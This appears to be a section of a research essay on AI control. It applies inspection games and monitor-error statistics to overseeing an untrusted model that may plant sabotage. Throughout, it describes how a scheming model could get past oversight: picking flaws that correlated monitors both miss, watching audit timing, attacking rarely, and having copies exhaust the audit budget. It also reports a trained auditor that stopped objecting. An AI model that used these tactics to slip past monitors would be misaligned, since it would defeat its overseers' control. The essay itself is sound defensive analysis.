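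Overlap between two monitors' errors reduces false alarms. If each monitor flags 5% of harmless actions and the company reviews every action that either one flags, independent errors produce about 98 false alarms per 1,000 harmless actions, while identical errors produce 50.

A common game therefore has to specify how the checks fail jointly. With two checks, this takes a joint miss rate and a joint false-alarm rate in addition to each check's own rates. With nine checks, there are 512 possible patterns of hits and misses on a harmful action, and nine separate miss rates leave the probabilities of most patterns unspecified. All these rates are averages over some set of actions. A red team that can predict which actions both monitors miss will choose from those, and then even a joint miss rate of 1% gives little protection.

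### How often different models fail together

Several research teams have measured how often different language models make the same ordinary mistakes, but not how often they miss the same sabotage. The results are a reason to doubt that the models' errors are independent, but at most a rough guide to how correlated those errors would be in a control protocol.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and when one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. Two monitors with this correlation that each miss 10% of cases would both miss about 6%.

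Using monitors from different companies doesn't seem to help much. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. The models correlate partly because some pairs are hard for every strong model. Adjusting for this lowered the average correlation among the six models from about 0.47 to 0.28. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, though, because sabotage that is hard for both monitors to spot still gets through.

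The results are more encouraging for an overseer whose trusted model is weak. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small models that anyone can download, which were right only 66% of the time. The correlation between a small model's errors and a strong model's was just 0.07 on average. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, the joint error rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The six strong models were wrong 11% of the time on average. With a correlation of 0.42 between their errors, two of them would both be wrong on about 5.3% of pairs. A strong model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%, even though the small one makes three times as many errors. But they would disagree on about 35% of pairs, compared with about 11% for two strong models, and someone has to settle each disagreement. On a second dataset about safety, the correlation between small and strong models'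 errors was higher, at 0.17.

Adding more judges brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one most common among 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

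k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

No matter how many judges are added, together they are equivalent to fewer than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of the items are ambiguous, which could explain some of these shared errors. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

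A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a correct answer loses the vote when too few models give it. An overseer with an audit budget can check whatever any one monitor flags, as long as the budget also covers the false alarms.

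The overlap seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. In both sets, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for models from the same company.

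Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It needs this correction because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The researchers also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for those models' accuracy. If monitors behave the same way, a miss rate applies only to the monitor and untrusted model it was measured on, and an experimenter who replaces either one has to measure it again.

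People may be a better source of independent checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But none of these studies measured how often a person and a model miss the same flaw in a program. A human auditor who relies on an AI summary of the code could also miss the flaws the AI missed. Bodkin and colleagues require developers to explain their work without AI assistance during an audit, and the same rule might make sense for auditors.

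### Asking the same model again

Resampling depends on how much one model's answers vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in substance, in all of 15 further samples. Comparing samples can't reveal such an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses experiments in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered hard four-option science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong.

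Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. On open-ended mathematics, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 19–59% of the time with reasoning on and 10–38% with it off. On multiple-choice questions, where matches are more likely by chance, they matched 74–77% of the time with reasoning on and 59–65% with it off. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. That left fewer errors for resampling to correct, but the remaining ones were harder to find by comparing answers.

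Software is closer to the company's problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote on each output raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, as in plain resampling, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Programs from different models looked less alike, but they still failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. An overseer who compares only the text of two versions may therefore find many differences and miss a flaw they share.

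Knight and Leveson found this problem in human-written programs in 1986. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

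Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Most of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, and much less from catching mistakes that several programs shared.

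## Solving a game with a limited number of checks

Even a company whose auditor never misses a flaw has to decide which work to audit. Game theorists have studied this kind of decision since the 1960s, when they worked on how to verify arms control agreements with a small number of site visits. In their models, called inspection games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee follows the rules, and the inspectee would gain by breaking them unnoticed. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of these models, including accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

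Melvin Dresher described a classic inspection game in 1962, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solved a more general version. In the simplest case, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, and the inspectee can commit at most one violation. The inspectee can count the inspections as they happen. The game is zero-sum. If the inspectee commits a violation in a period without an inspection, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and the inspectee then pays the inspector a penalty b and the game ends. If the inspectee never commits a violation, both get 0.

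In the company's case, the untrusted model submits a program one part at a time and may hide one flaw in it. After each part, the model finds out whether the company audited that part.

### Two parts and one audit

Suppose there are two parts, one audit and a penalty of b = 1. The table gives the company's payoff for each combination of choices on part 1.

| | Part 1 is honest | Part 1 has the flaw |
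| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Company audits part 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Company saves the audit | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the company has used up its audit, so the model can safely put the flaw in part 2. The entry below it is 0 because the company still has its audit for part 2, so the model does better by staying honest.

Let p be the probability that the company audits part 1. If part 1 is honest, the company's expected payoff is −p. If part 1 has the flaw, it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The company maximizes the lower of the two payoffs by setting −p = 2p − 1, which gives p = 1/3 and a game value of −1/3.

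The company therefore saves its audit for part 2 two-thirds of the time. If the model couldn't see whether the company had audited part 1, the company could toss a coin to decide which part to audit and get 0 on average wherever the flaw was. Letting the model watch the audits lowers the company's average payoff from 0 to −1/3. An imperfect auditor lowers it a little further. If the auditor overlooks 20% of flaws, the top-right payoff falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the same calculation gives p = 38% and a value of −0.38.

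### Ten parts and two audits

Longer games can be solved backwards. Each stage is a table of the same kind, whose entries are the values of games with fewer parts left. Von Stengel found that the value for one planned violation is

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For two parts, one audit and b = 1, the formula gives −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3 again. For n = 10 and m = 2, the numerator is C(9, 2) = 36 and the denominator is b² + 10b + 45.

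| | No penalty (b = 0) | Penalty equal to the gain (b = 1) |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Value with no audits | −1 | −1 |
| Value with two audits | −36/45 = −0.80 | −36/56 ≈ −0.64 |
| Chance that the company audits part 1 | 20% | 18% |

The two audits improve the company's result by 0.20 without a penalty and by 0.36 with one. Without a penalty, it would take between three and four audits to reach −0.64. Two research teams with the same audit budget and equally good auditors could therefore report quite different results just because one counted a catch as a gain and the other as the absence of a loss. The formula also covers catches that come too late to prevent all the harm. If a caught flaw still harms the company half as much as an uncaught one, then b = −0.5 and the value is about −0.89.

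The penalty also changes the best schedule. With b = 0, every pair of parts is equally likely to be audited, and the model gains nothing by watching for audits. With a penalty, the company tends to save audits for later parts. If it has only one audit, the first nine parts are equally likely to be audited, and the last part is 1 + b times as likely as each of them. With b = 1, the probability is 1/11 for each of the first nine parts and 2/11 for the tenth.

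Von Stengel showed that the best schedule is the same whether the inspectee plans one violation or several, and whether or not earlier ones succeeded, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. This helps a method that works stage by stage, because an overseer usually never learns that a flaw got through. The company can also use the same schedule without knowing how many flaws the model plans to plant, although the value of the game depends on that number. Without a penalty, a model that tries to plant a flaw in every part gets an average of 2.67 flaws through before the company catches it, compared with 0.8 for a model that plans only one.

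### Announcing the odds

Committing to a mixed strategy makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because the company's guarantee already assumes the opponent's best reply. But most real inspections aren't zero-sum, because inspectors usually would rather there were no violations than catch them.

Suppose that in the game with two parts and one audit, the company loses 0.5 when it catches a flaw, perhaps because it has to repair the program, and the model still loses 1. If neither side commits to a strategy, each has to make the other indifferent. If the company audits part 1 with probability p, the model's expected payoff is p if part 1 is honest and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p if it has the flaw. These are equal at p = 1/3, as before. If the model puts the flaw in part 1 with probability q, the company's expected payoff is −(1 − q) − 0.5q if it audits part 1 and −q if it doesn't. These are equal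 at q = 2/3, and the company's payoff is then −2/3.

Suppose the company announces that it will audit part 1 with probability 1/3, and the model believes it. The model still gets 1/3 whatever it does, so it loses nothing by being honest on part 1. If it is honest, the company's payoff is −1/3, which is half its loss without the announcement, at the same audit probability. The company can break the tie by announcing a probability slightly above 1/3, which makes honesty strictly better for the model. The model still exploits part 2 whenever the company has used up its audit.

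To get this result, the company must commit, which means giving up the option to save the audit. Otherwise, if it expected an honest part 1, it would rather save the audit, and the model could predict that and plant the flaw. In practice, the company might have software draw the audits at random and not let a manager cancel one when a deadline is close. Von Stengel illustrates commitment with a roulette wheel whose odds the inspectee can verify.

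The company should announce the odds but keep the draw secret, so that the model can't tell in advance which parts will go unchecked. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives an example from public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the equilibrium of Avenhaus's game, fines would cover the cost exactly. He suspects that they fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone.

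A monitor can also commit to its threshold in advance. In another of Avenhaus's models, an inspector verifies a treaty with a test that sometimes gives false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector decides each time whether to run the test, the inspected state breaks the treaty with some probability. If the inspector always runs the test and announces the false-alarm rate in advance, it can choose a rate at which the state complies. For an AI monitor, this would mean deciding, before the untrusted model starts work, what suspicion score triggers an audit, and not raising that score when the flags become inconvenient.

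### Spreading checks over targets

Dresher's game is about when to inspect, whereas a Stackelberg security game is about what to protect when some targets matter more than others. Kim and colleagues want to apply this kind of leader–follower game to AI oversight. The defender moves first by setting the probability of covering each target, then draws at random which ones to cover. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw, and attacks one target.

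Suppose the company can audit only one of two parts of its code. An unaudited flaw would cause a loss of 100 in the payment code or 40 in the reporting code, and a flaw in the audited part causes no loss. If the company audits the payment code with probability c and the reporting code otherwise, its expected loss is 100(1 − c) when the flaw is in the payment code and 40c when it is in the reporting code. These are equal at c = 5/7, or about 71%, where the expected loss is 28.6 wherever the model puts the flaw. If the company always audited the payment code, the model would attack the reporting code and cause a loss of 40. If the company chose by coin toss, the model could attack the payment code and cause an expected loss of 50.

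Security agencies have used such games for years. Kim and colleagues say the users include the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport, and cite studies estimating that the games have saved the US government over $100 million. They propose three uses in AI oversight. The first is choosing which human feedback to recheck before a company trains a model on it, since corrupting 1–5% of such data can noticeably shift a model's behaviour. The second is dividing evaluators among subjects such as medicine and law before a model's release, and the third is deciding which model to trust with which task.

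In these proposals the attacker is usually a dishonest person or bad luck, and the paper has no experiments. The idea carries over easily to audits of an untrusted model's code if each part of the program is a separate target, but it isn't clear that this holds, because a flaw can depend on two parts that each look harmless alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many AI tasks are built from others in this way and that nobody knows how to represent them as targets. They also point out that the list of targets is open-ended, whereas an airport has a known number of terminals, and that the payoffs may shift quickly.

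### Many agents at once

Companies often run many copies of a model, so an overseer may face many agents at once. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a closely related problem in which many people apply for benefits and an office can audit only some claims. The office commits to its audit rates first, and each applicant then does what is best for himself. If more than one outcome is possible, Das and colleagues assume the office gets the worst one.

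In their example, half of the applicants qualify for a grant of 1 and half for a grant of 2. An audit costs the office 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the larger grant pays 4. Someone who qualifies for the smaller grant gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4p on average by lying, where p is the audit rate for larger claims. He lies if p is below 25% and is honest if p is above it. The office's payoff, which includes the benefit of paying the right people, jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.88 as p passes 25%.

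At an audit rate of exactly 25%, lying and honesty are equally good for him. Von Stengel assumes that an indifferent inspectee obeys the rules, but under Das and colleagues' assumption, everyone lies at this rate. No audit rate is then optimal, because the office can always do slightly better by moving a little closer to 25% from above. This is a strong argument for a safety margin in a control protocol, because an overseer who audits at the calculated threshold but has slightly underestimated the gain from cheating will fail to deter it.

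A fixed budget has a threshold too. Suppose there are 100 applicants, and the office sees all their claims before it decides how many to audit. If everyone claims the larger grant, 25 audits give each liar a 25% chance of being caught, which isn't enough to make honesty strictly better. So with a budget of 25 or less, universal lying remains a possible outcome whatever policy the office announces, while a budget of 26 is enough to rule it out. Yet once everyone is honest, only 50 people claim the larger grant, and the office needs only about 13 audits to keep them honest. An experimenter who counted only the audits carried out would wrongly conclude that a budget of 13 was enough.

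Das and colleagues assume that no single applicant can affect the overall pattern of claims and that no applicant makes a sacrifice for the group. These assumptions may not hold for copies of one model. If the copies share a goal, some could accept being caught to use up the audit budget, so it would be safer to treat them all as a single player.

### An auditor with its own incentives

So far the auditor has done whatever the company decided. But an auditor may be a contractor or another AI model trained with its own rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the auditor as a player. In its game, a solver gives a good or bad answer, and the auditor decides whether to check it.

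Let x be the probability of a good answer and y the probability of an audit. The solver gains an extra T (for temptation) from a bad answer, and loses P (the penalty) if an audit exposes it. Compared with a good answer, a bad one is therefore worth T − yP to the solver. The solver is indifferent when

y = T / P.

The auditor earns K for catching a bad answer, loses F for auditing a good one, and pays C for every audit. On average, an audit is worth (1 − x)K − xF − C to the auditor, and not auditing is worth 0. The auditor is indifferent when

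x = (K − C) / (K + F).

This is the only equilibrium if T is less than P and K is more than C. If the solver's answers were always good, the auditor would stop auditing. The solver would then switch to bad answers, the auditor would start auditing again, and the solver would go back to good answers.

The audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs, and the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's. If T = 1, K = 19, F = 1 and C = 1, then x = 18/20, so 10% of the answers are bad whatever the penalty.

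| Penalty P | Audit rate | Bad answers | Bad answers that nobody catches |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |

Quadrupling the penalty cuts the audit rate to a quarter, and slightly more bad answers get through than before. Agarwal and colleagues note that political scientists have known about this "paradox of penalties" since around 1990, and that laboratory experiments only partly confirm it. Inspectors do inspect less when punishments are higher, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts.

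The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an audit rate. With P = 5, announcing a rate just above 20% makes good answers strictly better for the solver, so it gives no bad ones. With P = 20, a rate just above 5% is enough. These are almost exactly the audit rates in the table, but the share of bad answers drops from 10% to zero. Every audit now finds a good answer, so the auditor loses F + C = 2 each time it audits, or 0.4 per answer with the smaller penalty and 0.1 with the larger one. A committed auditor therefore benefits from a larger penalty. Das and colleagues prove that in their model a higher penalty never hurts the office, because it can lower its audit rates in proportion and keep the same deterrence.

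The equilibrium also depends on who receives the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, the transport company keeps the fines. In equilibrium, it checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare is €3, the fine €60 and a check costs €1.20, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2% don't pay. Doubling the fine to €120 halves both shares, to 2.5% and 1%. The higher fine reduces fare dodging because it also increases what the company earns from each passenger it catches.

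Higher stakes can replace checks only up to a point. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers an organisation that commits to inspecting a random share, say 10%, of the code modules that have passed a first evaluation. In this model, as the organisation inspects less and raises the payment for inspected work in proportion, its result approaches what it would get if inspections were free. But the largest possible payment grows without limit, and the chance of receiving any payment shrinks towards zero. No real organisation could afford such payments, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would turn down the contract.

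The company's game can treat the auditor as part of the rules only if somebody has already committed the auditor to the protocol. Otherwise, the auditor is a third player. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a way to restore something like a commitment. The auditor flags answers it thinks are wrong, and a more reliable judge reviews all of these plus a random share of the others. Neither the solver nor the auditor can predict which unflagged answers the judge will see, so an auditor that stays silent to save effort risks a penalty for any error the judge finds. The judge's reviews also use up the audit budget.

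### Training both sides

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver and an auditor together. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model for writing code. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote a single test meant to fail if the program had a bug, or declined to object. The researchers ran the programs on known tests to see which were correct.

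In the main version, an algorithm chose from eight sets of rewards after each of 80 training rounds, based on which sets had recently led to good results. On held-out problems, the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% with one fixed set of rewards, 60.8% with simple right-or-wrong rewards, and 62.2% when only the solver was trained.

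The run with fixed rewards is the most interesting for the theory because its auditor practically stopped auditing. At a checkpoint a little past the middle of training, it declined to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain this in line with the theory, saying that objecting was no longer worthwhile because the solver had improved. That doesn't fit the held-out results very well, since about 60% of the attempts were still wrong programs and an auditor should have had plenty to catch. The rewards could also explain the silence. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for staying silent about a wrong program. A small model that often writes faulty tests would learn to stay silent under those rewards even if the solver never improved.

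Much of the reduction in wrong programs came from the solver declining to answer, and it was fairly good at choosing when to decline. When the researchers forced it to attempt every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined and on 58% of all problems. But some of the eight reward sets gave a much higher reward for declining than any of the three comparison runs did, so the changing rewards may not account for the whole reduction. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the share of wrong programs was 57%, compared with 84% under right-or-wrong rewards, but the solver also solved fewer problems.

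Each version was trained only once, and the wrong programs were ordinary mistakes, not sabotage. The experiment still shows that an auditor can stop working during training while its rewards stay the same. A control experiment with a trained monitor should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate again after training, under the conditions in which the overseer will use it.

### Models that don't respond to penalties

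An obvious objection is that an AI model isn't a rational offender. It may do harm by accident or for reasons unrelated to its chances of being caught. It's also unclear what would count as a penalty. When Agarwal and colleagues write that a model has an incentive, they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. That kind of incentive doesn't apply to a deployed model that is no longer being trained. Its overseer can shut it down, but the threat of shutdown deters the model only if it has something to lose.

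The objection doesn't affect the values of the zero-sum games. The company that audits part 1 with probability 1/3 expects to lose at most 1/3 whether the model plans its moves well or picks them at random, just as the goalkeeper's guarantee holds against a kicker who knows no game theory. If the model is harmless, the company loses nothing. Rationality matters only in the search for the worst case, which requires a competent red team.

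The results about commitment and penalties are much more vulnerable, because they rely on deterrence. In the solver–auditor example with P = 20, auditing just over 5% of answers leads to no bad ones. If the solver ignores the penalty and always gives bad answers, almost 95% of them get through. With P = 5 and an audit rate just over 20%, a little under 80% would get through. The protocol that needs the fewest audits when the solver responds to the penalty therefore lets the most bad answers through when it doesn't. Avenhaus gives a similar condition for treaties. If a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, an inspector can deter it only with a miss rate below b/(b + d). This limit approaches zero as b does.

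A rational opponent that dislikes penalties is therefore not the worst case. To be safe, an overseer should calculate the audit budget as if the model didn't mind being caught, and treat any deterrence as a bonus. In Dresher's game with ten parts and two audits, that means planning for −0.80 rather than −0.64, unless catching the flaw benefits the overseer in a way that doesn't depend on the model's preferences.

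Kim and colleagues defend a different pessimistic assumption, that the attacker can observe the audit policy. They call this "a conservative design principle" and expect a policy that still works when part of it leaks to work in milder conditions too. If the attacker can't observe the policy, the defender has only been more careful than necessary, whereas the human in Overman and Bayati's cooperative game has no protection if the agent turns out to be hostile.

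Arms control officials made a related complaint to Avenhaus, that analysts always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replied that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. The same reply applies to a company that objects to a red team because its model seems friendly.

Caution can still increase losses. In the example with payment and reporting code, the cautious mix of audits loses 28.6 on average, wherever the flaw is. Suppose the model is honest but careless, and 90% of its flaws are in the reporting code. A company that knew this would audit only the reporting code and lose 100 × 10% = 10 on average, which is 18.6 less per flaw than with the cautious mix. But if the company is wrong and the flaws are deliberate, it would lose 100 per flaw by auditing only the reporting code.

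## Scoring safety, usefulness and cost together

The games solved so far came with payoffs, such as 1 for an undetected flaw or 100 for a flaw in the payment code. An experiment instead produces several kinds of measurements, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

A protocol needs at least three scores. Safety is how little harm gets through, usefulness is how much good work the company ends up with, and cost is what the checks take in staff time, model runs and delay. It's easy to do well on two of these by giving up the third. A company that throws away everything the untrusted model writes is safe and needs no checks, but it gets no work done. If it accepts everything, it gets the work without spending anything on checks, but it also gets the sabotage. If experts audit every line, the software is safe and useful, but the audit costs more than the company can afford.

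*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control robots, keeps its safety-related scores separate from task success for this reason. Its scoring principles also include penalising failures instead of letting averages hide them, and not counting the absence of a failure as a success. The last principle matters for control experiments because a test in which the untrusted model never attempts sabotage produces no misses under any protocol.

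*ParEvalLayer* (2026) cites an audit of benchmark papers on AI agents. Many of the papers disclosed too little about costs, scoring and the handling of failures for outsiders to interpret the results.

### The Pareto frontier

Suppose that a company tests four protocols with the same audit budget, so that only safety and usefulness differ.

| Protocol | Sabotage stopped | Useful work finished |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
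| Strict | 95% | 40% |
| Moderate | 70% | 65% |
| Lenient | 50% | 95% |
| Erratic | 45% | 60% |

One protocol dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Moderate and Lenient both dominate Erratic, so no company that cares about these two scores should choose Erratic. None of the other three protocols dominates another, so they form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no available option dominates. Moving along the frontier always means giving up some of one score to get more of another.

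Some evaluations of AI agents already report results this way. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and published frontiers of accuracy against cost. On one benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. They also found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. If the extra reasoning also costs more, as it usually does, the high-effort setting is worse on both accuracy and cost in those cases.

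### One payoff from several scores

A game can't be solved with a frontier alone, because each player needs one number to maximize. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum. With scores z₁, z₂ and so on, and a positive weight for each, the payoff is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ.

The option with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto frontier, since any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some options on the frontier may never have the highest sum, whatever the weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, explains that this happens where the frontier bends inwards. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such options unsupported and warns that a weighted sum can miss them when the choices are discrete, as they are in a short list of protocols.

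Moderate is unsupported, which means a company that ranks protocols by a weighted sum of safety and usefulness will never choose it. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on usefulness. Strict beats Moderate when 95w + 40(1 − w) > 70w + 65(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.5. Lenient beats Moderate when w < 0.6. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so another protocol always scores higher than Moderate.

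This may not matter much if the company can use a mixed strategy. If it tosses a coin to choose between Strict and Lenient for each program, it stops 72.5% of sabotage and finishes 67.5% of the work on average, beating Moderate on both scores. Even in the worst case, if each figure in the table comes from the most damaging attack on that protocol, the coin toss does at least as well as the average of the Strict and Lenient figures, because the model has to pick one attack without knowing which protocol it faces. But a company that can't keep the draw secret, or that needs every program to meet a minimum standard, might reasonably prefer Moderate.

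### Two monitors and the price of a miss

Weights on percentages are hard to interpret, so a common unit, such as the cost of one review, is more helpful. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the untrusted model's actions is harmful. Monitor A flags 95% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. Monitor B flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A person reviews each flagged action once and always judges it correctly. The table shows the results for a million actions.

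| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Harmful actions caught | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful actions missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Reviews | 100,850 | 10,790 |

Using A instead of B prevents 150 misses and takes 90,060 more reviews, or about 600 reviews for each miss prevented. If a review costs $25, A is cheaper only when a miss costs more than about $15,000. A leaked password file could easily cost more, and a broken button on a website would probably cost less.

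The company could also use no monitor or have people review everything. The same calculation gives the cheapest option for each price of a miss.

| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Cheapest option |
| :--- | :--- |
| Below about 13 | No monitor |
| About 13 to 600 | Monitor B |
| About 600 to 18,000 | Monitor A |
| Above about 18,000 | Review every action |

Accuracy would again be a terrible payoff, since it would rank B (99.0%) above A (90.0%) and no monitor at all (99.9%) above both.

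With a fixed audit budget, the company may do best by combining the monitors. Suppose the budget covers 50 reviews per 1,000 actions. If the company uses A and reviews a random half of the flags, it catches about 47% of the harmful actions. If it uses B and puts the spare reviews toward random unflagged actions, it catches about 81%. It can also run both monitors and secretly pick one at random to follow for each action, choosing A 43.5% of the time. That uses all 50 reviews and catches about 86.5%. Provost and Fawcett describe this kind of hybrid in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* and show that it sometimes beats every detector it is built from. They plot each detector's catch rate against its false-alarm rate and draw the tightest outward-bulging boundary around the points. A detector inside that boundary is never the best choice, whatever the costs and harm rates, so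 the overseer can discard it.

### The red team chooses how often to act

The figure of 600 reviews depends on the assumption that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. If p is the share of harmful actions, Provost and Fawcett give the expected cost per action as

p × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm).

After adding the reviews of correctly flagged actions, A and B cost the same when a miss costs

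1 + 0.6 × (1 − p) / p

reviews. The 0.6 is the 9-point difference in false-alarm rates divided by the 15-point difference in catch rates.

| Share of harmful actions | A is cheaper if a miss costs more than about |
| :--- | :---: |
| 1 in 10 | 6 reviews |
| 1 in 100 | 60 reviews |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 reviews |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 reviews |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 600,000 reviews |

Provost and Fawcett raise this concern about fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes from month to month. In a control game, the red team chooses how often to attack, so an experimenter who fixes the rate at 1 in 1,000 is setting part of the red team's strategy rather than a property of the environment.

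The worst rate of sabotage for the company depends on when play ends. If the company never shuts the model down, a model that sabotages every action costs the most, and against it A costs less than B whenever a miss costs more than one review. If the company shuts the model down after the first catch, a model that keeps trying gets an average of about 0.05 harmful actions (0.05/0.95) past monitor A and 0.25 (0.2/0.8) past monitor B. These averages don't depend on how far apart the attempts are, provided the job is long enough. Even a single attempt in the whole job succeeds 5% of the time against A and 20% against B, so it does most of the harm that repeated attempts would do. A red team therefore gives up little by acting rarely, and the company pays for false alarms the whole time.

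Real monitors usually give a suspicion score, so the blue team also chooses the threshold for a flag. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) models this choice as a leader–follower game in which the defender leads and its loss includes damage and investigations. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender draws the threshold at random. As the penalty for false alarms grows, the defender shifts towards higher thresholds and raises fewer alarms. In both models the best threshold depends on how the losses are weighted, so a miss rate measured at one threshold is of limited use to an overseer who would choose another.

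### When one monitor is better for everyone

Sometimes people don't need to agree on how to weigh safety, usefulness and cost, because one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. David Blackwell proved that source X is at least as good as source Y for every decision-maker, whatever the payoffs and initial beliefs, if and only if Y is a degraded copy of X, which economists call a garbling. This means somebody could produce Y's reports by adding random noise to X's reports, without looking at the action itself.

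One half of the theorem is easy to see. If Y is a degraded copy of X, a person who has X can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with Y, so X is at least as useful to them as Y. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, proves the harder half by comparing all the ways of matching actions to situations that each source allows. If Y isn't a degraded copy of X, Y allows at least one way that X doesn't. Under some payoffs, this way is strictly better than everything X allows, so a decision-maker with those payoffs prefers Y.

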